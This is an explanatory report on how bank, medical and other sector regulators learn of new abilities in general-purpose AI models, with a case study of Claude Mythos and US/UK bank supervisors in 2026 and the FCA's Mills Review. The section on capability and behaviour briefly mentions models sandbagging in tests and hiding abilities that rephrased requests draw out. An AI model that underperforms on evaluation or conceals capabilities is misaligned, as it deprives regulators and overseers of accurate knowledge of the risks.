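# How sector regulators can detect new capabilities in general-purpose AI models they do not license

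## What a capability jump is and which regulators could notice one

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of tasks and are not built for any one sector. Banks, hospitals, shops and the public all use them. Sector regulators each have powers over one industry or one body of law, and those responsible for finance, medicine, competition and data protection do not approve AI models as such. A model can gain a new ability from one week to the next, and the regulator whose sector it affects may have no arrangement for being told. Bank supervisors faced this problem in 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos.

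A bank might offer its customers an assistant for questions about accounts and loans, using a model that another company trained. The bank pays that company for access, sends it each question through an application programming interface (API), a connection between two programs, and shows the reply under its own name. The company that trained the model and offers it to others is the developer. The bank, which uses the model in its own product, is the deployer. Sometimes a host between them runs the model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Mistral, a French developer whose model Microsoft runs on its cloud servers.

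Knowledge of the model is divided along the same chain. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, the host handles the traffic, and the deployer knows what its customers ask and what goes wrong. Customers expect confidentiality, and companies guard commercial secrets, so little of this reaches a government unless someone asks for it.

### Four sources of a jump

A capability jump is a rapid increase in what a model can do that is large enough to change the risk in a regulated sector. This excludes most progress in AI, such as improvements in writing poems. A bank supervisor, for example, would be very concerned if a model became able to imitate a customer's voice well enough to pass a telephone security check, even if the model's average test scores had hardly changed.

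The most visible source of a capability jump is a new model release. Developers announce releases, so the regulator knows when they happen. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that eight of the nine developers it examined keep public release notes, which record launches and prices more fully than anything else. It is harder to know what a new model can do in the regulator's sector, because some abilities appear unexpectedly during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, adds that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

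A developer can also change a model already in use without telling anyone, which Abraham and Bucknall call a silent update. The change may be to the model itself, its standing instructions, its filters, the tools it may use, the computing budget for each answer, or the routing that decides which model replies. The name customers use can stay the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. Only two of the nine developers flag safety-relevant changes in their notes, and none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model being served is the one in its published safety tests.

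Hidden changes to model services are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports more than thirty likely changes across 189 services queried hourly for over four months. The method registers any systematic difference, including new hardware, so the count is evidence that hidden changes happen but little evidence of how often they bring new abilities.

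A capability jump can also come from new tools or software around an unchanged model. The software, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, passes the model its instructions, gives it tools, manages its memory and determines when it should stop. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a benchmark of unfamiliar environments that a model must work out for itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% in the official harness, and OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes its improvement to much the same two changes. In the dispute that followed, ARC Prize defended a common set-up as the fair way to compare models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus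 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A common set-up is sound for ranking models, but a regulator needs to know what a model does in the strongest set-up that people can actually get.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as web research and file reading. For one model, Claude Opus 4.7, changing the scaffold moved accuracy on the harder questions by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software defect are counted as failures. One scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so the gap is not due to scaffold design alone. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a much smaller effect on programming tasks. Results for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, and most of those gaps were statistically indistinguishable from zero. But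 the amount of text the model had to process per solved task differed by up to a factor of forty. This affects cost, which matters to a regulator because more people can use an ability when it is cheaper.

Finally, someone may discover an ability that the model had all along. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, explains why testing cannot rule this out. If a model lies once in a hundred tests, that is strong evidence that it can lie, but a model that never lies in those tests may still be able to. When someone discovers a hidden ability, the model itself has not changed, but people now know how to get more from it, and that is enough to change the risk.

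*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the further training that developers give a model after its initial training. This training may make the model more reliable at something it could already do, or it may enable it to do something new. If the model already had the ability, older copies probably have it too, and withdrawing the latest version will not remove it.

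Who first learns of a jump depends on its source. The developer knows about its own releases and updates. A bank may cause a jump by connecting its assistant to a payment system, without the developer knowing. Any user can be the first to discover an ability the model already had, including a criminal with good reason to keep it secret.

### Capability and behaviour

A model's capability is what it can do, while its behaviour is what it does by default, given ordinary requests and with the developer's safeguards in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction between capabilities and "propensities". Either can change without the other, so a regulator that monitors only one can draw the wrong conclusion.

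A model's behaviour is easier to change than its capabilities. Chauvin and colleagues recount three times in 2025 when users of the social network X encountered a version of the model Grok with modified standing instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other. None of these changes required a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. A medical regulator would want to know about that change, but a capability test would not have revealed it.

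The opposite case, in which a model has a capability but doesn't show it, is more dangerous for detection. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse to identify people in anonymised records. A data protection officer who asks directly is refused, and may conclude that the model lacks the ability. Another user rephrases the request, or breaks it into small steps, and gets the names. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, computing budget or further training to get a model to show its full ability. A test without it mostly measures behaviour rather than capability. Experimenters have also seen models perform worse in tests than in other settings, which the report calls sandbagging.

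An official who tests the developer's public chatbot to learn what the bank's assistant can do may also be misled. The bank's assistant may run an older or newer version of the model, with different instructions and filters. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven developers offering both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated version the chatbot is running.

### Three kinds of authority

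Financial regulators get most of their authority by licensing firms. A bank needs permission to operate, and once it has permission it must submit regular reports, allow inspections and answer its supervisor's questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes finance's regulatory instruments as the most developed of any sector, because they regulate decisions rather than the technology used to make them. A lender must validate its model, explain its lending decisions and answer for them. By default, then, a supervisor sees a model as one part of a firm's business and knows roughly as much about it as the firm does.

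The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators in April, acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI (models that produce content or act on their own) from the guidance, on the grounds that they are novel and changing fast. The regulators still expect banks to control such tools through their general risk management, but a review of a bank's models under this guidance need not cover an AI assistant the bank uses.

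Medical regulators approve products. A device's maker states what the device is for and submits evidence that it works. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also agree in advance to a change control plan, which sets out how the maker may later modify an AI device. The regulator therefore has a detailed file on each approved product but none on the general chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser. Whether it should have one is a question about the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary between activities that need permission and those that do not. There are gaps inside the perimeter too. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) argues that the FDA's plans and software rules do not fully account for models that users can prompt to do a range of tasks.

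Competition and data protection authorities enforce general law that applies to everyone. No firm needs their licence to offer a model, and they can open a case against the developer as readily as against a bank that uses the model. But they receive no regular information about what models can do. They learn of a new capability when a person complains, when a company reports a merger or a data breach, or when their own staff look for it. A bank supervisor, by contrast, routinely monitors the banks that deploy models but in most cases has no direct power over the developer.

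*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) shows how widespread the resulting gap is. The sample includes the European Union but not the United States or China. Four in five of the governing bodies it maps have mandates older than general-purpose AI, and legal duties tend to fall on deployers, platforms and supervised firms, which those bodies were already regulating for other reasons. Prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Laws about use apply once somebody has used an ability, which happens after the capability jump.

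### Rules written for single-task systems

Most of these rules date from a time when an AI system had one job. A typical example is a credit-scoring model, whose developer trains it on some past loans and checks its predictions for others against whether those borrowers repaid. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a test is useful to a regulator because it has an obvious target, covers a bounded set of inputs, and can be repeated by another tester. The US bank guidance relies on the same features. Under it, development begins with a clear statement of purpose, validation generally comes before first use, and the bank then compares the model's outputs with real outcomes.

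A general-purpose model has no single purpose to state. Its developer trained it on a broad task, such as predicting missing text, and its performance on a given job depends on the prompts, tools and further training that others add. The deployer also cannot keep the model unchanged after validating it. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update models, safety policies and infrastructure while the connection the deployer uses stays the same.

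Monitoring after deployment can also miss capability jumps. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that hospitals expect a single-task model, such as one that predicts sepsis, to get worse as patients come to differ from those in its training data. Hospitals therefore watch for decline on that one task. This monitoring does not detect a capability jump, in which a model becomes better at something nobody was measuring.

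They propose monitoring by shared ability instead of by task. They imagine a hospital that uses one model for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Missing information turns up so rarely in each that staff could see that the model fails on long inputs only by combining the reports. The example is hypothetical and hasn't yet been tested in a trial, but the reasoning should carry over to regulators. A regulator that collects reports from two hundred hospitals could see a pattern that no single hospital can, because each hospital sees only its own few uses of a model.

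Researchers disagree on whether regulators should focus on how models are used or on the models themselves. Wang and colleagues want rules to target uses and consequences, because a model's technical features, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, are poor guides to harm. They would allow rules based on those features only for severe risks that use-based rules cannot feasibly address. Schwab and colleagues stress that capabilities are set in training, pass to every system built on the model, and are not visible from any single application. The disagreement is limited, since the first position mainly concerns where to place legal duties and the second where to look for capabilities. The second matters more for detection, because a regulator that looks only at uses will usually learn of a new ability after someone has used it.

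### From signal to decision

To detect a new capability, a regulator has to receive information about it, understand what it means and get it to someone who can act. Suppose an update lets a bank's AI assistant complete web forms, and fraudsters find that it will open accounts in other people's names. An engineer at the bank notices odd traffic and mentions it in a routine technical report to the supervisor. Someone at the supervisor then has to recognise that the traffic points to a new route to fraud, and that other banks using the same model are probably exposed. The warning must then reach someone with the power to act, for instance by requiring banks to switch the feature off.

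Each of these steps can fail while the others work. The last is easy to neglect. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every AI evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on what it finds. Follow-up also matters in health care, where incident reporting works best when it is tied to standard corrective action, as Stein and colleagues note.

Regulators can compare channels of information using three measures. Detection lag is the time between a capability becoming available and the regulator knowing of it. If the capability lay unnoticed in a model, it makes sense to measure the lag from when a user first works out how to elicit it, though the regulator may never learn that date. A missed jump is one that the regulator never learns of through the channel. A false alarm is a signal that leads staff to investigate a jump that did not happen or that makes no difference to the sector.

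Improving one measure tends to worsen another. Chauvin and colleagues' test can detect a single step of further training, so it would miss few changes to the models it can monitor. But most of its alerts would probably have nothing to do with a new ability. A regulator that waits for confirmed harm will have few false alarms but a long lag. Missed jumps are the hardest of the three to measure because nobody has a full list of what a model can do.

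## How bank supervisors learned of Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On the same day the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of several of the country's largest banks to warn them about it. This is the best-documented case of financial regulators learning of a jump in the capabilities of a model they do not license. Press reports, Senate testimony and an access-to-information request in Canada show what happened almost day by day, although many details come from unnamed sources.

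Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes how the company used Claude Mythos to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic had not trained the model for this work. According to a memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), the ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Engineers with no security training could run the model overnight and have a complete, working attack by morning.

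Banks were clearly at risk because they use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. But Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) pointed out that none of Anthropic's examples specifically concerned a financial institution. The closest was a browser flaw that would have let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

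### What officials knew before the announcement

The first public signal came on 26 March, when Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in a data store that anyone could search. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and warned that it signalled a coming wave of models that could outpace defenders. The company confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers. A bank supervisor who read the business press therefore had this warning twelve days before Anthropic announced the model.

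Some officials had heard about Mythos earlier, in private. On 29 March Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, put the warnings at least a month before 10 April, which would mean early March. Anthropic has said, and heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* repeats, that it briefed senior officials before any external release. The date is still unclear, because many of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, and "external release" could mean either the announcement or the day the partners got access.

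It is also unclear whether anyone briefed a bank supervisor. Anthropic told Platformer, in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that its briefings included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other infrastructure from hackers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, also heard from the company. Neither supervises banks. A source quoted in RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* said the briefings also included "key industry stakeholders". These accounts do not name the Federal Reserve, though the phrase "senior officials" could easily cover it.

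The earliest documented involvement of a financial official is a telephone call in which Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies about the security of AI models and the response to cyberattacks. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, places the call a week before the release. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* dates it to April and treats it as a reaction to Mythos's demonstrated capabilities, so the exact order of events is uncertain.

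Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports that financial institutions also warned Bessent about the risk advanced AI models posed to critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems, and that he then took a more active role in AI policy. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Mueller's sources do not say when the warnings came, and bank leaders had voiced similar concerns for years. Still, supervised firms raised their concerns about AI with Bessent without waiting for an attack.

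### The meeting of 7 April

Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gathered the bankers at the Treasury in Washington. According to Bloomberg, those summoned included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. The officials wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Many of the executives were already in the city for a trade group meeting, which made it much easier to gather them at short notice.

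The lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell thought it more likely that the meeting grew out of Anthropic's earlier talks with the government, and the record of private warnings supports that view. The timing could also suggest that officials reacted to the announcement within hours.

Accounts differ on who decided to keep the model from the public. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said on television on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold it back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic said it first needed safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs. If Hassett was right, the government had some influence over the release, whereas on Anthropic's account officials learned of a decision the company had made itself.

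Other central banks followed within days. The Bank of Canada met with the country's major banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England was preparing a similar meeting with bank and insurance executives.

### Who could use the model

Roughly 50 organisations had access to the model at first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). JPMorgan, the largest US bank, was the only bank among the launch partners that Anthropic named. If it was one of the partners with several weeks' experience of the model, it had used the model before the Federal Reserve's chair warned its rivals about it. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also had access by 20 May, when *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) described secretive teams at the banks working with the model.

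Access within the US government followed no obvious plan. Axios reported in April that CISA had been briefed on the model but did not have access to it. The National Security Agency was using it, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. CAISI was reportedly testing it. Semafor reported that a week after warning the banks, the Treasury was still seeking access to look for flaws in its own systems. By 20 May the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, was running a trial with the model.

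Banks outside the United States waited longer for access to Mythos. At the end of May, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said UK banks had not yet arranged access (Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*). On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would extend access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

The US government then interrupted the rollout of the next version. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards that the company had just released to the public. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials feared users could get around those safeguards. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The department restored access for selected partners on 26 June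 and lifted the controls four days later. It had imposed them under export-control law on national security grounds, which no bank supervisor could have done.

The Federal Reserve was still asking for access on 15 July, ninety-nine days after the meeting at the Treasury. CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported that day's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee by Kevin Warsh, who had succeeded Powell as chair. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," Warsh told Senator Jack Reed. He said he did not want to single out Mythos, and had been asking authorities across the government to give the Federal Reserve and other institutions access to a range of new models so that they could protect themselves.

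Warsh's answer is mainly about defence. The Federal Reserve runs payment systems and wanted to find the flaws in its own software before anyone else did. It could learn something about the model by asking the banks that had access to it. But without access of its own, it could not check their answers or try the model on a problem that no bank had thought to examine.

### What the supervisors did

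On 29 April, Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of the country's banks and insurers. OSFI warned that models "such as Anthropic Claude Mythos" greatly shorten the time available to deal with a risk, and it listed practices firms could adopt to respond faster. Banks usually count on having days or weeks after a flaw is discovered before an attacker first uses it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, notes that regulators rarely name a product. The email became public only in July, when Reuters obtained a partly redacted copy through an access-to-information request.

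In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks. Noonan and colleagues reported on 20 May that the regulators wanted to give banks time to strengthen their systems while both sides tested the new technology. The pause was a sensible use of scarce security staff, but it limited one of the main ways supervisors find out what a bank knows, during a spring when the banks were learning a great deal about the model. People familiar with the decision said that examiners were still discussing cyber issues with the firms and that the delay did not mean less oversight.

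On 15 May the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Bank of England and Treasury published a joint statement on the most advanced AI models. They judged that these models' cyber capabilities already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and scale and lower cost. They said firms should be able to fix large numbers of flaws quickly, including those in suppliers' and open-source software, and boards should understand the risk well enough to set direction. According to a note at the end, the statement draws together existing messages and is not intended to introduce new expectations. A firm that already met the UK's rules on operational resilience therefore had no new duty.

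In July the Bank of England went further and set up a standing channel. The Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) describes a group in which systemically important banks and market infrastructures, such as payment and clearing systems, share their experience of using advanced AI for cyber defence. The FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre also take part. Banks that have a new model can quickly share what they learn with banks that do not, and the authorities hear it at the same time. However, membership is limited to groups with headquarters in the UK, and the forum's stated purpose is cyber defence, so a new ability to manipulate customers or evade fraud checks would fall outside it.

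### Where the warning slowed down

There is a fairly strong case that detection worked. Anthropic privately briefed officials, the Treasury Secretary was discussing the security of AI models with developers around the time of the release, and the banks received their warning on the day the news became official. The public could not use any model of this class until Fable 5 appeared in June. Supervisors therefore had about two months' notice, so the detection lag was negative when measured against that date. The private briefings may also have been wider and more useful than the public record shows.

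The advance notice was less secure than it looks, because people outside the chosen group also gained access to the model. TheWrap, citing Bloomberg, reported that unauthorised users had reached Mythos in April through an outside vendor. There were not two months to prepare before those users had access.

Bank supervisors heard about Mythos before they understood it. At first the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had to rely largely on Anthropic's description of its own model. Parts of the US government could test it, and the UK's AI Security Institute made its own measurements, but there is little public evidence that such results reached American bank supervisors in April. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI plan, told The Hill (*Anthropic's Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert*, 2026) that the administration "was not prepared to deal with this".

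Bank supervisors' normal work on AI would not have helped much. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explains that Federal Reserve supervisors have spent nearly a decade monitoring how banks use AI (Bowman, 2026). But Mythos was dangerous because an attacker could use it against a bank, whether or not the bank used the model itself. The revised guidance on model risk, which excludes generative AI, came out ten days after the meeting at the Treasury. Even if it had covered generative AI, a bank that validated every model it used would have learned nothing about a model used by an attacker.

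Bowman also said that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to the model. The meeting at the Treasury on 7 April was for the largest banks. A small bank that relies on the same software could read about the model in the news, but it probably had no team to act on the information.

Not everyone thought the government then did enough. In a letter to Bessent of 3 June, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, complained that he and the banking agencies had "merely convened a meeting" and asked for access. She criticised plans to cut the Federal Reserve's supervision staff by 30 per cent. She also objected to a proposed rule that would let examiners act on a weakness only if it was likely, not merely possible, that it would cause material financial harm. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, but her objection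 to the rule is relevant to any new capability, because examiners will find it hard to show that harm is likely when nobody has yet used the capability in an attack.

The warning had reached people with authority by early April. But in the early stages of the response, Bessent was unhappy with the slow pace set by Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, and the two disagreed over who was responsible for what, according to Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*.

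### If Anthropic had said nothing

Almost everything the supervisors knew about Mythos in early April came from Anthropic, including the leaked draft, which existed only because the company was planning an announcement. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune he was struck by society's reliance on "the judgment of a handful of private actors". If Anthropic had kept the model for its own use, or had sold it quietly to a few customers, the supervisors might not have learned of it.

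A bank might have told its supervisor about Mythos. JPMorgan had the model, and banks were already raising concerns about AI with Bessent. But JPMorgan had it because Anthropic chose to include a bank, and a customer with early access to a secret product may well have to keep quiet about it. If no bank had been given access, supervisors would have had no bank to ask.

The people who maintain widely used software might have noticed that something had changed, because Anthropic sent them a sudden run of excellent reports about decades-old flaws. But they would have had little reason to tell a bank supervisor, and a company determined to stay silent would not have sent the reports.

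Government testers could have found the ability if they had had access to the model. In practice they needed the developer's cooperation to get that access, as CISA's position in April shows.

An attack would eventually have revealed the ability, but only after causing serious harm. An earlier case suggests that attacks are also a poor way to identify the model involved. Nolan recounts that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including financial institutions. Anthropic detected the campaign, investigated it for ten days and notified the affected organisations. A bank that detects an intrusion can see the damage to its own systems, but it usually cannot tell which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one.

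A supervisor who followed earlier releases would also have had good grounds to expect a model like Mythos during 2026. In February, OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high" cyber capability, and Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6 could find unknown flaws in working software. But these disclosures too came from developers, and a supervisor could not have learned from them that Mythos existed in March.

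Anthropic had reasons to disclose what Claude Mythos could do. It needed partners to help repair the flaws, and it planned to sell them access to the model. A developer has less to gain from publicising an ability that has no defensive use, such as imitating a bank's customers. If Anthropic had stayed silent, supervisors would most likely have heard of the ability from a competitor. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Supervisors who learned of the ability from such a release would have found out on the same day as criminals.

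## When a general-purpose model does regulated work: financial advice and medical devices

Attackers could use Claude Mythos against banks, but a general-purpose model can also do regulated work itself. If someone gives a chatbot their age, salary and savings and asks whether to move their pension, they may get much the same answer as a licensed adviser would give. If they describe a rash, they may get a diagnosis. The adviser needs a regulator's permission, and a company that sells software for diagnosing rashes has to follow medical device law. The chatbot's developer usually has neither obligation, however good its answers become.

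Neither financial services law nor medical device law sets a threshold for ability. In UK finance, a firm needs permission if it carries on certain activities as a business. In both the UK and the United States, a medical product's legal status depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. If a new version of a model goes from poor to excellent at giving financial advice or doing the work of a medical device, but the developer's business and stated purpose stay the same, no new duty arises and nobody has to tell the regulator.

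### The UK test for financial advice

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned from Sheldon Mills, a senior FCA official, gives the fullest account of the UK position. It explains that a firm needs FCA permission if it carries on a specified activity in relation to a specified product or investment "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The Treasury sets this perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes. The test does not depend on the technology a firm uses, so it applies equally to a bank that gives advice through an AI model and one that employs human advisers.

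Regulated advice means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Guidance mostly consists of giving information or narrowing down the options, without making a personal recommendation. Explaining what an index fund is would be guidance, while telling a 58-year-old with £40,000 in cash to put half of it into a particular fund would be advice. Targeted support, a recent addition, lets authorised firms make recommendations on pensions and investments to groups of customers with common characteristics.

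A chatbot can move between all of these in a single conversation. Mills writes that general-purpose models may give highly personalised recommendations based on what users tell them, which goes beyond what licensed firms can do under targeted support. Licensed firms told the review that they cannot offer similar help, while AI platforms may have comparable influence over customers without the same obligations.

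The FCA holds that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit but that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably come under it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). In practice, a tool's status depends heavily on what it was built for, even though the formal test concerns activities.

Gareth Fatchett of FS Legal Solicitors disputes this position in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). He points out that the FCA accepts that people use these models to make investment decisions and has warned that the answers may be misleading or out of date, yet maintains that the users are not receiving regulated advice. He and his colleagues tested that conclusion by asking several widely available models for financial advice.

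He has a good argument. If the test depends on the activity, a personal recommendation should not stop being one because a chatbot makes it, and developers that charge subscriptions plainly have commercial purposes. A developer could reply that its business is selling access to a general tool and that it never set out to give investment advice. Fatchett acknowledges "genuine legal complications", and Mills also treats the matter as unsettled and wants lawyers to examine how the "by way of business" test applies to general-purpose tools and where advice begins in a conversation.

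The answer also affects what the FCA can find out. If Fatchett is right, developers need permission, and the FCA could supervise and question them as it does any other firm. If the FCA is right, it has to learn about their models in some other way.

### What the Mills Review found out about users

Mills commissioned an online survey of 5,026 UK adults with a bank account, carried out between 21 and 29 April 2026. Of those who manage any part of their own finances, 16 per cent already used AI to help. Use was higher for difficult decisions, at 20 per cent among people reviewing investments and 17 per cent among those managing debt, compared with 7 per cent among those dealing with bills and subscriptions. Between a fifth and a quarter of people who used AI for their finances had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements.

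Most people still wanted to make the final decision. When the survey described possible future services, 36 per cent said they would probably or definitely use an AI that makes recommendations, 30 per cent one that asks permission before each action, and 20 per cent one that acts alone within preset goals. People may behave differently when offered a real product, so these figures are better evidence of current attitudes than of future use.

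The survey also found that only 40 per cent of respondents knew there was no formal route to compensation if something went wrong after someone used a general-purpose AI service for financial advice. The rest believed that protections existed or did not know. A later FCA survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments found that about 80 per cent of the less experienced investors had used AI to help them invest. EconoTimes reports that 44 per cent of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) puts the figure for young investors at 40 per cent.

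These surveys show the FCA how many people rely on chatbots and how well they understand the risk, but not how good the advice is or whether it has recently changed. They are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. The April answers appeared in a July report, and Mills notes that developers had released more than 20 frontier models since he began work in late 2025. A survey could still detect a capability jump indirectly if better answers led many more people to use chatbots for their pensions, but only after they had started doing so.

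The review received some direct evidence about the quality of AI advice. Debt advisers described having to steer clients back to a safer course after a general-purpose AI service had given them incorrect information. These cases include only people who later sought human help, so they leave out those who followed bad advice and never contacted an adviser, as well as those who got excellent advice.

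### What Mills recommended

Mills made seven recommendations. The first was that the FCA should consider reviewing, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose models to manage their money and what harm might follow. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the regulatory perimeter, or make no changes. The other six cover coordination between authorities, the shift to more autonomous AI, the FCA's AI Lab (where firms can test their systems), standards for AI agents that act for customers, AI tools for the FCA's own supervisors, and a public service to help people with financial decisions.

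He also suggested that the FCA continuously monitor activity outside the perimeter, tracking people's reliance on AI, how much autonomy they give it, evidence of harm, and changes in how developers make money. The last could matter a great deal, since a chatbot that earns a commission for recommending a particular savings account looks much more like a financial business. But none of the four measures what the models can do.

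Elsewhere in the review, Mills recommends that the FCA monitor how advances in frontier models affect the regulatory perimeter, and that it build a relationship with the UK's AI Security Institute so that it hears of advances that matter to finance. The link with the institute is probably his most useful proposal for early detection, because the institute tests models and the FCA could hear of a new ability before customers start relying on it.

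Knowing what models can do would help the FCA loosen rules as well as tighten them. Only about 9 per cent of UK adults get traditional financial advice, and Mills thinks AI could help many of the rest. He suggests that the FCA might let licensed firms use models to give more individual recommendations if the models become more capable and make fewer errors. To make that decision responsibly, the FCA would need to know how often the models are wrong.

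For the longer term, Mills proposed that the FCA ask the government for more powers. One route is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a particular activity under FCA regulation without requiring full authorisation. He also wanted the FCA to have stronger powers over critical third parties, the suppliers on which much of the financial system depends, and direct powers under the digital markets and consumer law that the Competition and Markets Authority now enforces.

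### The FCA's answer

The FCA responded on 19 October in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. She said the FCA was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work. She called on AI providers to use "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to help people understand the limits of chatbot advice. EconoTimes reports that the FCA set no deadline. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) quotes Rusu as saying that the answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear.

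Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI and called this the proportionate response (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). This leaves little room for Mills's longer-term proposals, which depend on the FCA asking the government for new powers.

If more than half of adults do not know that they would have no formal route to compensation, a disclaimer shown when they ask for advice is an easy way to inform them and could prevent some losses. But the FCA cannot learn from a disclaimer how good a chatbot's advice is, because a developer could add the same one to a chatbot that is usually wrong about pensions and to one that is better than most advisers. People may also pay less attention to the disclaimer as the advice improves.

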